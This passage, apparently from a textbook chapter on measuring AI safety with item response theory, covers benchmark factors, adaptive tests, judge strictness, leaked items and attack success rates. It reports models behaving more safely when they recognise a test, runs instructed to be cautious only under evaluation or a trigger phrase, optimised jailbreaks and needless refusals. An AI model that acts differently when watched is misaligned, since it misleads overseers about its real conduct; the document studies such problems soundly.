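|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | Refusing harmful requests | LLM judge | Refusal strictness |
| SORRY-Bench | Refusing harmful requests | Fine-tuned language model | Refusal strictness |
| AHB | Refusing harmful requests | LLM judge | Refusal strictness |
| OR-Bench-Hard | Answering harmless requests that look harmful | LLM judge | Refusal strictness, reversed |
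| Do-Not-Answer | Refusing harmful requests | Classifier | Truthfulness |
| TruthfulQA | Truthful answers | Text-similarity model | Truthfulness |
| AdvBench | Refusing harmful requests | Phrase search | Contextual harm |
| Health-ORSC | Handling health requests that may be harmful in context | Phrase search | Contextual harm |

Systems that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones. Safety levels on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench correlated at 0.89 with each other, but at between −0.67 and −0.77 with levels on OR-Bench-Hard. Refusal strictness was almost unrelated to truthfulness.

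A single safety level is misleading when a new version of a system refuses more of everything. Suppose its score rises by 4 percentage points on each of the five benchmarks that reward refusing harmful requests and falls by 20 points on OR-Bench-Hard. The average over all eight benchmarks does not change, so a tester who used the average would report no difference, although users would get many more needless refusals. A tester who used only HarmBench would report a safer system.

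Changing the standard can also change which trait a test measures. If evaluators count only harmful answers as failures in the first round but also count needless refusals in the second, a very cautious system could go from the best score to one of the worst. A severity constant cannot describe this, because the change would hardly affect a system that rarely refuses harmless requests.

The last two columns of the table suggest that the factors may partly reflect how the benchmarks are scored. All four benchmarks in the refusal factor use a language model as the evaluator, both in the contextual harm factor use a phrase search, and the two in the truthfulness factor use neither. AdvBench and Do-Not-Answer reward refusing harmful requests, as HarmBench does, but belong to other factors. Their prompts also differ from HarmBench's, so the pattern does not prove that the evaluators created the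 factors. Re-scoring all the responses with one judge would show how many factors remain.

The HarmBench results contain another hint of an evaluator effect. The model fitted the data better when it gave every system a minimum chance of passing, however unsafe the system was. The researchers suggest that the judge may be lenient on some items, which would let even very unsafe systems pass them.

*BenchMIRT* (2026), from the non-profit research institute Ai2, fits several traits at once to results from 100 open-weight models on 16 benchmarks with more than 34,000 questions. Without being told which benchmarks were meant to measure safety, the method found two main traits, which Ai2 interprets as safety and general reasoning. Most jailbreak benchmarks followed the safety trait closely. BBQ, a test of social bias that researchers usually count as a safety benchmark, correlated 0.85 with reasoning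 and almost not at all with safety. One BBQ question describes a grandfather and grandson trying to book a ride, and a model that mixes up who did what can fail it without being biased.

Scores on WMDP, which tests knowledge that could help someone build a weapon, correlated at −0.89 with reasoning, because the test counts a lack of dangerous knowledge as safe. A new generation of systems that reasoned better but otherwise behaved the same would probably look safer on BBQ and less safe on WMDP. HarmBench's copyright questions were also associated with reasoning. Rewriting a judge's instructions changed the failure rate most in the copyright category, so testers have two reasons to report that category separately.

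Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, found that a single trait was enough to model safety across languages. In their factor analysis on MultiJail, a set of 315 harmful prompts in ten languages, the first factor was about 7.4 times as strong as the second, well above their threshold of 3. On another multilingual benchmark, the ratio was only 3.3.

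This result is consistent with the three factors, because MultiJail was not designed to measure truthfulness or needless refusals, and one judge scored everything. A single θ may therefore describe how reliably systems refuse harmful requests, even though it does not describe safety as a whole. Ai2 likewise notes that its own two traits could change with a different mix of benchmarks.

### Short and adaptive tests

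An *adaptive test* chooses each item according to the system's previous answers. It starts with a guess at θ, gives the item with the most information at that value, updates θ and repeats. In the two-parameter model, an item's information is:

a² × P(1 − P)

The adaptive test therefore selects highly discriminating items that the system has about an even chance of failing. Spagliardi and colleagues evaluated this method on six benchmarks. In each trial, they calibrated the items on most of the models, then compared the adaptive test's ranking of ten other models with the full benchmark's ranking. The table shows how many items the adaptive test needed to reach a rank correlation of at least 0.90, and the correlation reached with the same number of random items.

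| Benchmark | Items in full benchmark | Items needed by adaptive test | Correlation with random items |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 5,694 | 6 | 0.73 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 1,000 | 51 | 0.78 |
| HarmBench | 400 | 17 | 0.92 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 100 | 20 | 0.75 |
| WMDP (biology) | 1,273 | 78 | 0.86 |
| SafetyBench | 11,435 | More than 3,000 | 0.97 |

The savings were large on some benchmarks and absent on others. Random items did slightly better than the adaptive test on HarmBench. On SafetyBench, they reached 0.90 with about 556 items, while the adaptive test was still at 0.82 with 3,000. On AIR-Bench, the adaptive test's advantage disappeared by about 50 items. AIR-Bench has few highly discriminating items, so the adaptive test soon runs out of them, while a larger random sample includes some by chance.

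When all systems took the same random items, ranking them by θ was usually no better than ranking them by their raw scores. The benefit came from choosing the items well rather than from converting the answers to θ.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also built three fixed tests of 25 items, one for each factor, which together contain less than 2% of the full set of items. On models left out of the calibration, these tests ranked systems much as the full benchmarks did, with correlations of 0.94 for refusal strictness, 0.83 for truthfulness and 0.89 for contextual harm. Random tests of the same length reached 0.90, 0.67 and 0.87. About ten adaptively chosen items gave good rankings on HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard, but with 50 items, random selection estimated the full score at least as well as adaptive selection on five of the eight benchmarks.

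A test that ranks systems well can still miss a trend. The 25-item test of refusal strictness estimated the full score with a typical error of 0.047, or nearly 5 percentage points. The rise from 4.7% to 7.6% in the invented rounds is 2.9 points, so a test with that error could miss it.

Short tests are also more sensitive to a changed standard. Suppose an evaluator becomes stricter by 1 unit on one item. If all the items are equally informative, θ will appear to fall by about 0.1 on a ten-item test, but only 0.001 on a 1,000-item test. Adaptive tests probably also produce more disputed marks, because they select items that a system often fails. In the study of eight evaluators by Wan and colleagues, most disagreement concerned the small group of responses that included the failures.

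The choice of items can also go out of date because it depends on which models were used for calibration, and Ai2's models all date from March 2025 or earlier. Ai2 also points out that someone could use the item estimates to remove the most informative safety questions, leaving a weaker test that an unsafe model could pass.

### Detecting changed behaviour

Item estimates can also show that a system is behaving unusually during a test. A *person-fit* statistic measures how improbable a system's pattern of answers is, given its θ. A system that fails easy items but passes hard ones fits poorly, even if its total score is ordinary. When people take exams, this pattern can indicate cheating or carelessness.

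Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested this by instructing models to be especially cautious because they were being evaluated, whether on every item, only in their weakest category of harm, or only when a certain phrase appeared. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of ordinary models, person-fit flagged 90% of the runs with extra caution in one category and 97% of those with a trigger phrase. It flagged only 35% of the runs with extra caution on every item, because a uniformly cautious model looks much like an ordinary, safer one.

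Comparing θ with an earlier estimate for the same model caught 84% of the uniformly cautious runs. Together, the two checks caught at least 94% of runs of each kind. All the unusual behaviour came from simple instructions, so the results may not apply to a system whose training has taught it to behave differently when tested.

The researchers also compared individual answers with stored ones to check whether a hosted model had changed. One service gave different results on 34% of TruthfulQA items after two months, when repeated sampling of an unchanged model would explain about 2%. Normal variation depends strongly on the evaluator. Repeated runs through the same service differed on a median of 2.8% of items with a stable classifier, but on 25% with an evaluator that passed or failed answers by applying a cutoff to text similarity.

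These methods assume that the evaluator has not changed. A more lenient judge would raise the θ of an unchanged system, just as uniform caution does. The cautious runs raised θ by a median of 1.69. In the earlier HarmBench experiment with 12 sets of judge instructions, changing the instructions shifted one system's log-odds by 1.71. The scales are not identical, but changing the judge could shift θ enough to trigger a false alarm about the system.

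Testing several systems at once would help to distinguish a changed judge, which should affect many systems in the same round, from a changed system, which should stand out from the others. Person-fit could help in the same way. If a new rule affects only fraud prompts, for example, many systems should suddenly show the same odd pattern on those prompts.

### Separating the system, the item and the conditions

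The study of safety across languages comes closer to the problem of changing rounds, because it separates an effect on all prompts from effects on single prompts and systems. Zhang and colleagues model the log-odds of a safe response as:

a[(θ + δ) − (b + γ + τ)]

Here b is the prompt's difficulty in English. The language effect γ makes all prompts harder or easier in a given language, much as severity affects all the responses in a round. The term τ is the extra difficulty of one prompt in one language, and δ is one system's particular strength or weakness in a language. For English, γ, τ and δ are all zero.

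The data alone cannot separate γ from a shift in every system's δ, just as they cannot separate severity from θ. The model therefore relies on priors to divide the effect between γ and δ.

The researchers tested 16 models from five developers under different sampling settings, which control how random the output is, for a total of 61 configurations. Ten attempts at each prompt produced 1.9 million responses. Contrary to earlier studies, English had the highest failure rate for 22 of the 61 configurations, including all 16 configurations of xAI's Grok. On average, Grok failed on 22.0% of English prompts and 12.3% of Bengali ones.

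The prompt-specific term τ helped the researchers find faulty items. The prompts with the most extreme values included six serious mistranslations, one of which turned "hot-wire a car" into "warm a car". A similar term for each item in each round could help testers find prompts whose meaning or scoring had changed.

When the researchers hid a random fifth of the results, the model predicted them well. Given one safe and one unsafe response, it rated the safe one as more likely to be safe 94% of the time. When they hid all of one developer's results, this fell to 83%, compared with 86% for a simple table of average results for each prompt and language. Frozen item difficulties may therefore be less useful for a new developer's systems than for new versions of familiar ones.

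GPT-5.2 judged all the responses, and two other judges re-scored a sample from three of the configurations. The last column gives each change in the failure rate in log-odds.

| System tested | New judge | Failure rate with GPT-5.2 | Failure rate with new judge | Rise in severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 28.8% | 32.7% | 0.18 |
| GPT-4o mini | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6.6% | 9.7% | 0.42 |
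| DeepSeek Chat | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.8% | 3.6% | 0.25 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 28.1% | 27.0% | −0.05 |
| GPT-4o mini | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.5% | 7.8% | 0.20 |
| DeepSeek Chat | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.8% | 2.0% | −0.37 |

The researchers describe these shifts as small, and most of them are small in percentage points. But Gemini was stricter than GPT-5.2 on GPT-4o mini's responses and more lenient on DeepSeek's, where its measured failure rate was nearly a third lower. A tester who estimated Gemini's severity from one of these systems and applied it to the other would adjust the second system's failure rate in the wrong direction.

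### When many items shift the same way

To compare languages, Zhang and colleagues needed anchor prompts whose relative difficulty was the same in every language. The usual method, item purification, left them with no anchors once they had removed prompts that nearly every model passed or failed. Instead, they chose the 40 prompts whose relative difficulty seemed to shift least across languages. They then tested this method on simulated data, where they knew which prompts had shifted.

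Each simulated dataset was the same size as the real one. The researchers made some prompts 0.46 units harder or easier in languages other than English and counted how many of these prompts ended up among the 40 anchors.

| Share of all prompts that shifted | Share of anchors that shifted: equal numbers harder and easier | Share of anchors that shifted: all harder |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.4% | 0.5% |
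| 25% | 0.9% | 8.1% |
| 40% | 2.4% | 33.8% |
| 50% | 4.2% | 60.4% |

The method worked well even with half the prompts shifted when the shifts went in both directions. When all the shifts went in the same direction, it began to fail with 40% of prompts shifted, and at 50% it chose shifted prompts more often than a random draw would have. This agrees with Chen and colleagues' theoretical result that shifted items can be found without known anchors only when most items have stayed the same.

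A stricter evaluator would usually shift items in one direction. Suppose a new judge is stricter by 0.46 on 40% of the items, and a tester uses this method to choose anchors. About a third of the anchors would be affected, so an unchanged system would seem less safe by roughly 0.16. If the judge were stricter on half the items, the error would be about 0.28. Stored responses avoid this problem because the tester does not have to guess from the marks which items stayed the same.

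### Simulations with few or similar systems

In a simulation, researchers choose the true values of θ and b, use them to generate answers, and check whether the model recovers the values from those answers. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) did this under 18,000 conditions in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, using item properties and ability distributions from six widely used language-model benchmarks. They compared four estimation methods: marginal maximum likelihood, Markov chain Monte Carlo (which draws many samples of plausible values), variational inference (a faster approximation) and a neural network.

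The classical methods could become unworkable on large benchmarks. The methods that could handle that scale gave unreliable rankings and item estimates when there were few models or when the models' abilities did not follow a bell curve. AI systems often fall into clusters, because developers release several versions of the same model and many systems reach similar levels of safety. If an item's difficulty lies between two clusters, one cluster may all pass it and the other all fail it, and this clean split makes the item's discrimination impossible to estimate.

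The multilingual study has both features that Jiang and colleagues warn about. It used variational inference, and its 61 configurations came from only 16 models. Different settings of the same model had almost the same θ. Fitting only one configuration per model gave nearly the same ranking, with a correlation of 0.993. This supports the order of the systems but is weaker evidence about the item difficulties.

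*Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) cites conventional advice to have at least 200 test-takers for the two-parameter model, but it had only 15 models. Its two-parameter fit did not converge and gave θ values from −15.9 to 11.1. The Rasch model worked and ranked the models in the same order as their raw scores. *Coresets Before Score Sets* (2026) used item response theory with 18 models to identify similar prompts. When it repeated the analysis on different groups of those models, the rank correlation between the results ranged from 0.92 on one benchmark to 0.30 on another.

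*Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) argues instead that 12 models are enough for stable difficulty estimates. It removed one model at a time and found that the new estimates had an average correlation of at least 0.97 with the original ones on every benchmark. But this check could hardly have failed, because an item's average over all 12 models and its average over 11 of them share 11 results. Even if the models' results on each item were unrelated, the two averages would have a correlation of about 0.96. Splitting the models into separate halves, as Fonseca Rivera and colleagues did, is a much harder test.

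Even the 192 models of Fonseca Rivera and colleagues are slightly too few by the conventional standard, and Spagliardi and colleagues had between 29 and 82. Priors reduce the problem but do not add information. A safety team with results from a few dozen systems would probably do better with the Rasch model, or with difficulties that another group estimated from many more systems.

Fitting a latent-trait model can fail even with results from many systems. Qu, Heng and colleagues (2026), in *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models*, fitted results from 2,211 models on six capability benchmarks. A standard program for item response theory, mirt, failed to reach a solution on four of them. The researchers attribute this to awkward data, such as items on which nearly all models get the same result. Such items are also common in safety tests. In their simulations,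 another popular program, py-irt, was much less accurate than the alternatives. Their own method was faster and at least as accurate in most comparisons, though they designed it and chose the tests. A tester should therefore check that a program can recover known values from simulated data of the same size before trusting it with real results.

### Simulations with missing results

The advantage of latent-trait models is clearest when systems take different items, because a less safe system given easier items can look as good as a safer one. Kang (2026) simulated such cases in *The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure* to compare simple averages with the two-parameter model.

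One simulation had eight cybersecurity products and six types of attack, with a third of the combinations missing. Some weaker products faced only easy attacks, and some strong ones faced mostly hard attacks. Ranking the products by average success gave a correlation of 0.81 with the true order, while the two-parameter model recovered the order perfectly.

Kang then varied the amount of missing data and the range of item difficulties. In the most extreme case, 70% of the results were missing and systems tended to have taken items of similar difficulty. Simple averages had a correlation of 0.24 with the true order in that case, and at least 0.77 when results were missing at random. The model's estimates had a correlation above 0.99 in every condition. With complete data, the two methods generally agreed.

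These simulations favour the model, because Kang generated the answers from the same two-parameter formula that the model uses. One trait governed every answer, and each item kept the same difficulty. Each system made at least 100 attempts at every item it took, and at least three systems took each item. The study shows that when the model's assumptions hold, the model can correct for uneven coverage, while averages can still fail badly. Kang acknowledges that the study does not show that real evaluations follow the formula.

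Safety tests can easily have this kind of uneven coverage, since testers often write new, harder prompts for the newest systems. But the model in Kang's simulations has no term for how strict a judge is, so if a stricter judge marked only the newest systems, the model would attribute many of the extra failures to those systems.

### Testing a changing standard

Most of these studies compare many systems under one scoring scheme. They show when a latent-trait model can estimate item difficulty, how many traits it needs and how few items may be enough. They do not test whether the model can distinguish a stricter evaluator from a less safe system.

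Most studies that estimate severity use material other than safety tests. Sunkavalli comes closest to studying a changing standard by comparing old and new versions of LLM judges, but the judges score student essays. *Rating the Raters* measures severity in ratings of hate speech, and *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* measures it in ratings of news summaries. Choi and colleagues vary a judge's instructions to test its consistency, but do not follow a failure rate over time. None of these studies applies a latent-trait model to successive rounds of safety tests in which the true change in the standard is known.

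Another team could run such a test with the calibration and scored responses that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues have released. The team could divide the items at random into two sets, treat them as two rounds, and have a stricter judge score the second. The systems are the same in both rounds, so the correct change in θ is zero. The team could then fit the model with different anchor sets and measure how much of the stricter judge's effect appears as a change in θ.

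A second version could replace some systems in the later round with less safe ones, so that the systems and the standard change together. The team could also make the judge stricter on one category of harm, on half the items or on all of them. Theory and the anchor simulation suggest that the model would do well with stored responses that both judges have scored, and badly when the judge becomes stricter on all items and the anchors have to be inferred from the data.

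## Practice: where the assumptions fail for AI evaluations

In real evaluations, developers may train on published prompts, and attackers rewrite prompts until they work. Neither happens in simulations. Hosted systems also change after release, and some behave better when they recognise a test. Each can change an estimate of θ even if the system is as safe in use as before.

### Items that leak into training

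Evaluators who freeze item difficulties assume that an item will be as hard for next year's systems as it was for the reference group. If a prompt and a good answer to it enter a developer's training data, the developer's new systems may pass that item without having become safer in general. Suppose a system with θ = 3 takes 1,000 items with b = 0. It should fail about 47. If 500 of the items have leaked and the system passes all of them, it fails only about 24, and its θ appears to be 3.7.

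Leaked anchors can bias later rounds even if nobody uses them again. If a round combines leaked anchors with new items, the system passes nearly every anchor, so the analyst overestimates θ and attributes the system's failures on the new items to the items' difficulty. If the analyst then keeps those inflated difficulty estimates fixed in later rounds, every system scored on the new items looks safer than it is.

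*Position* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that large benchmark suites often absorb older ones, which makes it hard to trace where a prompt has appeared. It also argues that overall scores cannot separate real gains from gains due to leaked items. Exam developers watch the statistics of each reused question for shifts, and the same check could flag a leaked prompt. The check works when a few items have leaked, but if a whole public benchmark has leaked, all its items become easier together and none stands out.

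Developers are less likely to have trained on private prompts than on public ones. MLCommons, a non-profit association that develops AI benchmarks, has 12,000 public practice prompts and 12,000 private prompts in each language for AILuminate, its safety benchmark. A system that does much better on the public prompts than on the private ones has probably trained on them. However, *AILuminate Security* (Goel, Parrish and colleagues, 2025) took the prompts for a draft jailbreak benchmark from the public practice set. A system trained on those prompts could get a better baseline score, without jailbreaks, than it otherwise would, and jailbreaks might then appear to do more damage than they really did.

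Agents with web access can also find answers during the test. When Anthropic ran Claude Opus 4.6 with web search on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult questions, it blocked certain sites and had another model flag transcripts in which the agent seemed to have found the answers online. Staff then checked those transcripts and marked confirmed cases as incorrect.

### Attacks that adapt to the system

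Red teams, testers who try to provoke failures, seldom limit themselves to a fixed list of prompts. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes a preliminary study in which the company PRISM Eval optimised jailbreak prompts against a target model, raising their effectiveness from 8% to 78% in fewer than five steps. That is a change of 3.7 in log-odds, about seven times the drop between the two invented rounds at 4.7% and 7.6%. A tester who treated the first and last versions of a prompt as the same item would wrongly conclude that the model had become far less safe.

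PRISM Eval also found that techniques that worked against one system were often less effective against others. This is a problem for any model that gives each item a single difficulty. Suppose Attack X succeeds 60% of the time against System A and 10% against System B, while the rates for Attack Y are reversed. On average, the two attacks are equally effective and the two systems are equally resistant, so a Rasch model would give both attacks the same difficulty and both systems the same θ. It would predict a 35% success rate in all four cases, which is off by 25 percentage points each time.

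Adaptive testing makes the system that received the most effort look the least safe. It can also make an unchanged system look worse from year to year, because attackers learn. One response is to measure the effort an attack requires. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, compares four leading models by how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably jailbreak each one into assisting with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The jailbreak can differ between models while the goal and conditions stay the same. But the cost will probably fall as attack tools improve, so comparing models over time would require current attackers to try the old models again.

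### When attack success rates can be compared

Red teams usually report an *attack success rate*. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues argue that many comparisons of these rates are unsound, and that a comparison is meaningful when it meets two conditions. *Conceptual coherence* means that the two rates would measure comparable things if the testing were perfect. *Measurement validity* means that the prompts and the judge capture what the tester set out to measure.

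Coherence often fails because of how testers count attempts. The usual rate is the share of harmful requests for which an attack succeeded, not the share of attempts that succeeded. Chouldechova and colleagues examine a study that reported 89% for its own method and 31% for a rival, GCG. The rival got one response per request. The study's own method generated 392, eight under each of 49 settings, and a scoring model picked the most promising one. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 392 is:

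1 − 0.99³⁹² ≈ 0.98

The number of attempts alone can therefore account for a large difference. The size of the difference depends on how the chance of success varies between requests. The table shows three cases, each with a 1% success rate for single attempts.

| Attempts per request | Every request has a 1% chance | One request in 10 has a 10% chance | One request in 100 always succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
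| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 6.5% | 1% |
| 50 | 39.5% | 9.9% | 1% |
| 392 | 98.1% | 10.0% | 1% |

Chouldechova and colleagues reran the experiment on two Llama 2 models to see how much repeated sampling mattered in practice. They collected 49 responses to each of 100 requests under each of the 49 settings. The success rate for a single response stayed near 20% in nearly every setting. The share of requests with at least one success among their 49 responses rose as the settings made the output more random, because more requests went from almost no chance of success to a small one.

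They then sent one of these models 160 plain requests, with no jailbreak, 50 times each. At least one attempt succeeded for 83% of the requests. In an earlier comparison of 17 jailbreak methods, the best one reached 88% on that model with about the same number of attempts, and most of the others stayed below 60%. The judges were not identical, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but they suggest that some elaborate attacks add little to repeating a plain request.

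Repeating each request also gives the judge more chances to make a mistake. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses at random, a perfectly safe system would appear to fail on 98% of requests after 392 attempts at each.

Even with one attempt per request, a judge can be valid for one system and not for another. Let α be the true failure rate, TPR the share of real failures that the judge catches and FPR the share of safe responses that it wrongly flags. The expected measured rate is:

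measured rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

In one of the paper's examples, two systems both fail half the time, and the judge correctly classifies 80% of each system's responses. For System A, the judge catches 76% of failures and wrongly flags 16% of safe responses. For System B, the figures are 90% and 30%. The measured failure rates are therefore 46% and 60%, a gap of 0.57 in log-odds between two equally safe systems. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which this kind of error occurred, with judges often mistaking one of Claude 2.1's safe behaviours for a harmful one but rarely making that mistake with other models. They recommend reporting the judge's accuracy separately for each system.

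The prompts can also be invalid. The 160 requests included a question about how to use adult dating apps successfully, which a system can answer without breaking any reasonable policy. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering would clearly violate OpenAI's policy for only one of the ten requests about political activities. A system that answers such questions gets a higher failure rate without being less safe.

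### Whether calibrated attacks restore a common scale

The paper's examples compare systems and attack methods, but its conditions apply equally to comparing two rounds of testing. If the second round allows more attempts, uses a different mix of harmful requests or has a judge with different error rates, comparing the two attack success rates does not show whether safety has changed.

Stanford AIMS Lab's *Application*, another chapter of the textbook on AI evaluation, is more optimistic about reuse. It applies the two-parameter model to attacks, where θ is a system's resistance, so that testers can calibrate a bank of attacks once and score new models against it. It also accepts the conditions set by Chouldechova and colleagues, so the two positions are closer than they seem.

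An item bank can solve the problem of different prompts only if the attacks stay fixed and secret, and the attacks that were hard for the reference group to resist are also hard for new systems. An attack that a red team rewrites for each system meets neither requirement.

The number of attempts per item must also match the number used in calibration. Suppose a system with θ = 3 is tested on items with b = 0, calibrated with one attempt each. It fails 4.7% of them on a single attempt, but about 91% if it gets 50 independent attempts per item and any failed attempt counts as failing the item. An analyst who ignored the extra attempts would estimate a θ of about −2.3. Using the probability of at least one failure in 50 attempts would correct this, but only if the attempts are independent.

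The bank does not correct for a judge whose errors differ between systems. The model would treat the 0.57 gap between Systems A and B as a difference in safety. To rule out this mistake, testers need a written standard and human checks of the judge on responses from each system. They also need detailed records, because Chouldechova and colleagues found that such problems are often impossible to correct afterwards from summary results. A calibrated bank therefore handles changing prompts well if the attacks are fixed, but comparing rounds still requires separate evidence about the judge.

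### Systems that change after release

Retesting an old system can link two rounds only if the system is the same in both. In its August 2026 update for GPT-5.6, OpenAI reports comparison figures for the latest versions of earlier models and warns that these figures may differ from those published at launch. This helps customers choosing among current models but is less useful for measuring a trend, because a difference from the launch figure could come from a change in the model or in the test.

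The direction of the error depends on how the old model changed. If the developer made it safer after launch, it would fail less often on the new test than the launch version would have. The analyst would then underestimate how much harder the new test is, and so understate how much safer the successor is than the launch version. Downloaded weights avoid this problem, but they do not include the safeguards outside the model that, as Ghosh and colleagues note, developers can add to systems they host.

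### Systems that recognise a test

Some models behave differently when they recognise that someone is testing them. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic suppressed the internal representations associated with this recognition and repeated its automated behavioural tests. According to the system card, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Claude Opus 4.6*, some misaligned behaviour increased modestly, especially misuse and cooperation with harmful instructions from the operator. Other results changed little. Anthropic concluded that the model might be somewhat more willing to take part in harmful misuse in deployment than its tests suggested. Suppressing a representation may also disturb other parts of a model, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

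If new models recognise tests more often than old ones, the measured failure rate can fall even when behaviour in ordinary use hasn't changed. Suppose a system has θ = 2.5 in ordinary use and θ = 3.5 when it recognises a test, and all items have b = 0. The old version recognises 20% of the items as tests, and the new version recognises 60%. The measured failure rate falls from 6.7% to 4.8%, although both versions would fail 7.6% of the time in ordinary use.

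None of the methods for detecting a stricter judge would reveal this. Even if a new judge re-scored the stored responses perfectly, the false improvement would remain, because the responses were unrepresentative. Fixed items do not help if the system recognises them too. Person-fit statistics mostly miss a system that is more careful on every item. More direct evidence comes from comparing test results with a sample of real conversations, or repeating tests with the recognition suppressed, as Anthropic did.

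### Responses that depend on one another

The design of many safety tests breaks the assumption that responses are independent. Goel and colleagues applied every jailbreak tactic to each of 1,200 prompts. This prevents any tactic or prompt from dominating the results, but two versions of the same request are likely to succeed or fail together. Steps in an agent's run are also related, since an early misunderstanding can cause several later mistakes.

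Statisticians describe the loss of information with an *effective sample size*, the number of independent responses that would give the same precision. If n responses come in groups of m and any two responses in a group have a correlation of ρ, then:

effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Suppose that each of the two invented rounds had 100 basic prompts in ten versions, and that ρ is 0.3. The 1,000 responses in each round would provide only as much information as 1,000 / 3.7, or about 270, independent responses. Chance would produce a gap as large as the one between 4.7% and 7.6% about 16% of the time, instead of less than 1%, so the tester would no longer have good evidence that anything had changed. The standard error of θ would also nearly double, from about 0.15 to 0.29 in the first round.

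These figures assume that each round used different basic prompts. If both rounds used the same ones, the tester could compare results prompt by prompt, and much of the shared variation would cancel out. The effective sample size can shrink much more for agents. Twenty runs of 50 steps each also give 1,000 results, but if the correlation between steps in the same run is ρ = 0.5, they provide only about as much information as 39 independent results.

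Jo and Wilson propose a *clustered bootstrap* for tests that include several wordings of each question. The analyst draws questions at random, with replacement, and keeps all the wordings of each one together. Repeating this many times shows how much the failure rate would vary with a different choice of questions. The method corrects the width of the confidence interval but does not remove a bias that all the questions share.

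Calibrating on models from the same family can cause a similar problem. The earlier standard error of 0.23 for an item's difficulty holds only if the 77 models are independent. If they come in families of four and results within a family have a correlation of 0.4, the effective number of models is 35 and the standard error rises to about 0.34.

### When more of a trait is not safer

The formulas for θ assume that more of the trait always raises the chance of a safe response. This holds for abilities but not for every tendency. A system with too little caution takes dangerous actions, but one with too much may refuse to pass on an urgent warning. In *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) call such tendencies *propensities* and propose a model in which each item has an ideal range of the propensity.

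One of their examples offers a choice between a certain $10, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The second option is worth the most on average, at $15. A system that is too averse to risk takes the $10, one that is too fond of risk tries for the $500, and only systems in between choose correctly.

Let σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)), and let the ideal range run from b₁ to b₂. The chance of success is:

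P(success) = A × σ(a(θ − b₁)) × σ(a(b₂ − θ))

The first σ term is small when the system has too little of the propensity, and the second when it has too much. The constant A makes the chance of success exactly 1 in the middle of the range. The formula also uses a steeper curve for narrow ranges, so that the chance is close to 50% at each end. If b₂ is infinite, a high propensity never causes failure, and the formula becomes the ordinary two-parameter model.

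For an item with an ideal range from −1 to 1 and a basic slope of 1, a system succeeds with certainty at θ = 0, 57% of the time at −1 or 1, and 7% of the time at −2 or 2. If an update moves a system from −2 to 2, the system goes from reckless to overcautious. But if all the items have this range, the failure rate stays the same and an ordinary Rasch model shows no change. The new model would also need items with different ranges to distinguish the two versions, because a failure on these items could mean too little caution or too much.

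The researchers tested the model on twelve language models and four propensities, such as risk aversion and the tendency to answer without knowing. For each propensity, they wrote about 250 multiple-choice questions and used GPT-4.1 to estimate each question's ideal range from written rules. They used system prompts to push the language models towards one extreme or the other in seven steps. The estimated propensity followed the instructions closely, with a correlation of at least 0.9 in 37 of the 48 combinations of language model and propensity.

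Propensities also helped slightly to predict which questions a model would answer correctly on six other benchmarks, which the researchers had not designed for this purpose. Adding propensities improved predictions for a benchmark left out of the training data by about 0.02 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. There was no clear gain when the training data included questions from the same benchmarks. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) extends the approach to further propensities.

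The experiments did not cover refusals of harmful requests, but published safety results show why an ideal range could matter there. In Anthropic's tests for Opus 4.6, the model gave a harmful response to 0.36% of harmful requests and refused 0.68% of harmless ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave a harmful response to 2.05% of harmful requests and refused 0.09% of harmless ones. Reporting both rates is enough to show that neither model was better on both measures, without a new statistical model.

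### Three published series

The table shows what changed in three series of published safety tests and which comparisons remain reasonable.

| Series | What changed | Were older systems tested again? | What readers can compare |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLCommons: AILuminate v1.0 to the draft jailbreak benchmark | New evaluator, new reference system and only 1,200 prompts | MLCommons tested 39 unnamed systems, so readers cannot match them to earlier grades | Systems within one edition |
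| Anthropic: Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 | New prompts on explosives, and all prompts also in Hindi | Yes | Models within one system card |
| OpenAI: standard test to Production Benchmarks | Harder conversations replaced a test that recent models almost always passed | Yes, but in their latest versions | Current versions of models within one document |

### AILuminate's moving reference

AILuminate grades each system from Poor to Excellent. Apart from the top grade, the grades depend on how a system's rate of violating responses compares with that of a reference system:

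| Grade | Rate of violating responses |
|---|---|
| Excellent | 0.1% or less |
| Very Good | At most half the reference rate |
| Good | Between 0.5 and 1.5 times the reference rate |
| Fair | From 1.5 to less than 3 times the reference rate |
| Poor | At least 3 times the reference rate |

Ghosh and colleagues set the reference rate at the worse score of the two safest open-weight models with fewer than 15 billion parameters. They expect this reference to improve over time, which would raise the standard. A system with a constant 2% rate of violating responses would be graded Good when the reference rate is also 2%, Fair when it falls to 1%, and Poor when it falls to 0.6%. The grades help a buyer compare a system with its current competition, but they cannot show whether AI systems as a whole are getting safer, because the reference changes as they do.

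The same model can also get different grades in different editions of a benchmark. MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* grades Gemma 2 9b, a small model from Google, Very Good in English. After MLCommons (2025) added a French version, it graded the same model Good in French. The grades alone do not show whether Gemma gave more violating responses in French or the French reference was better.

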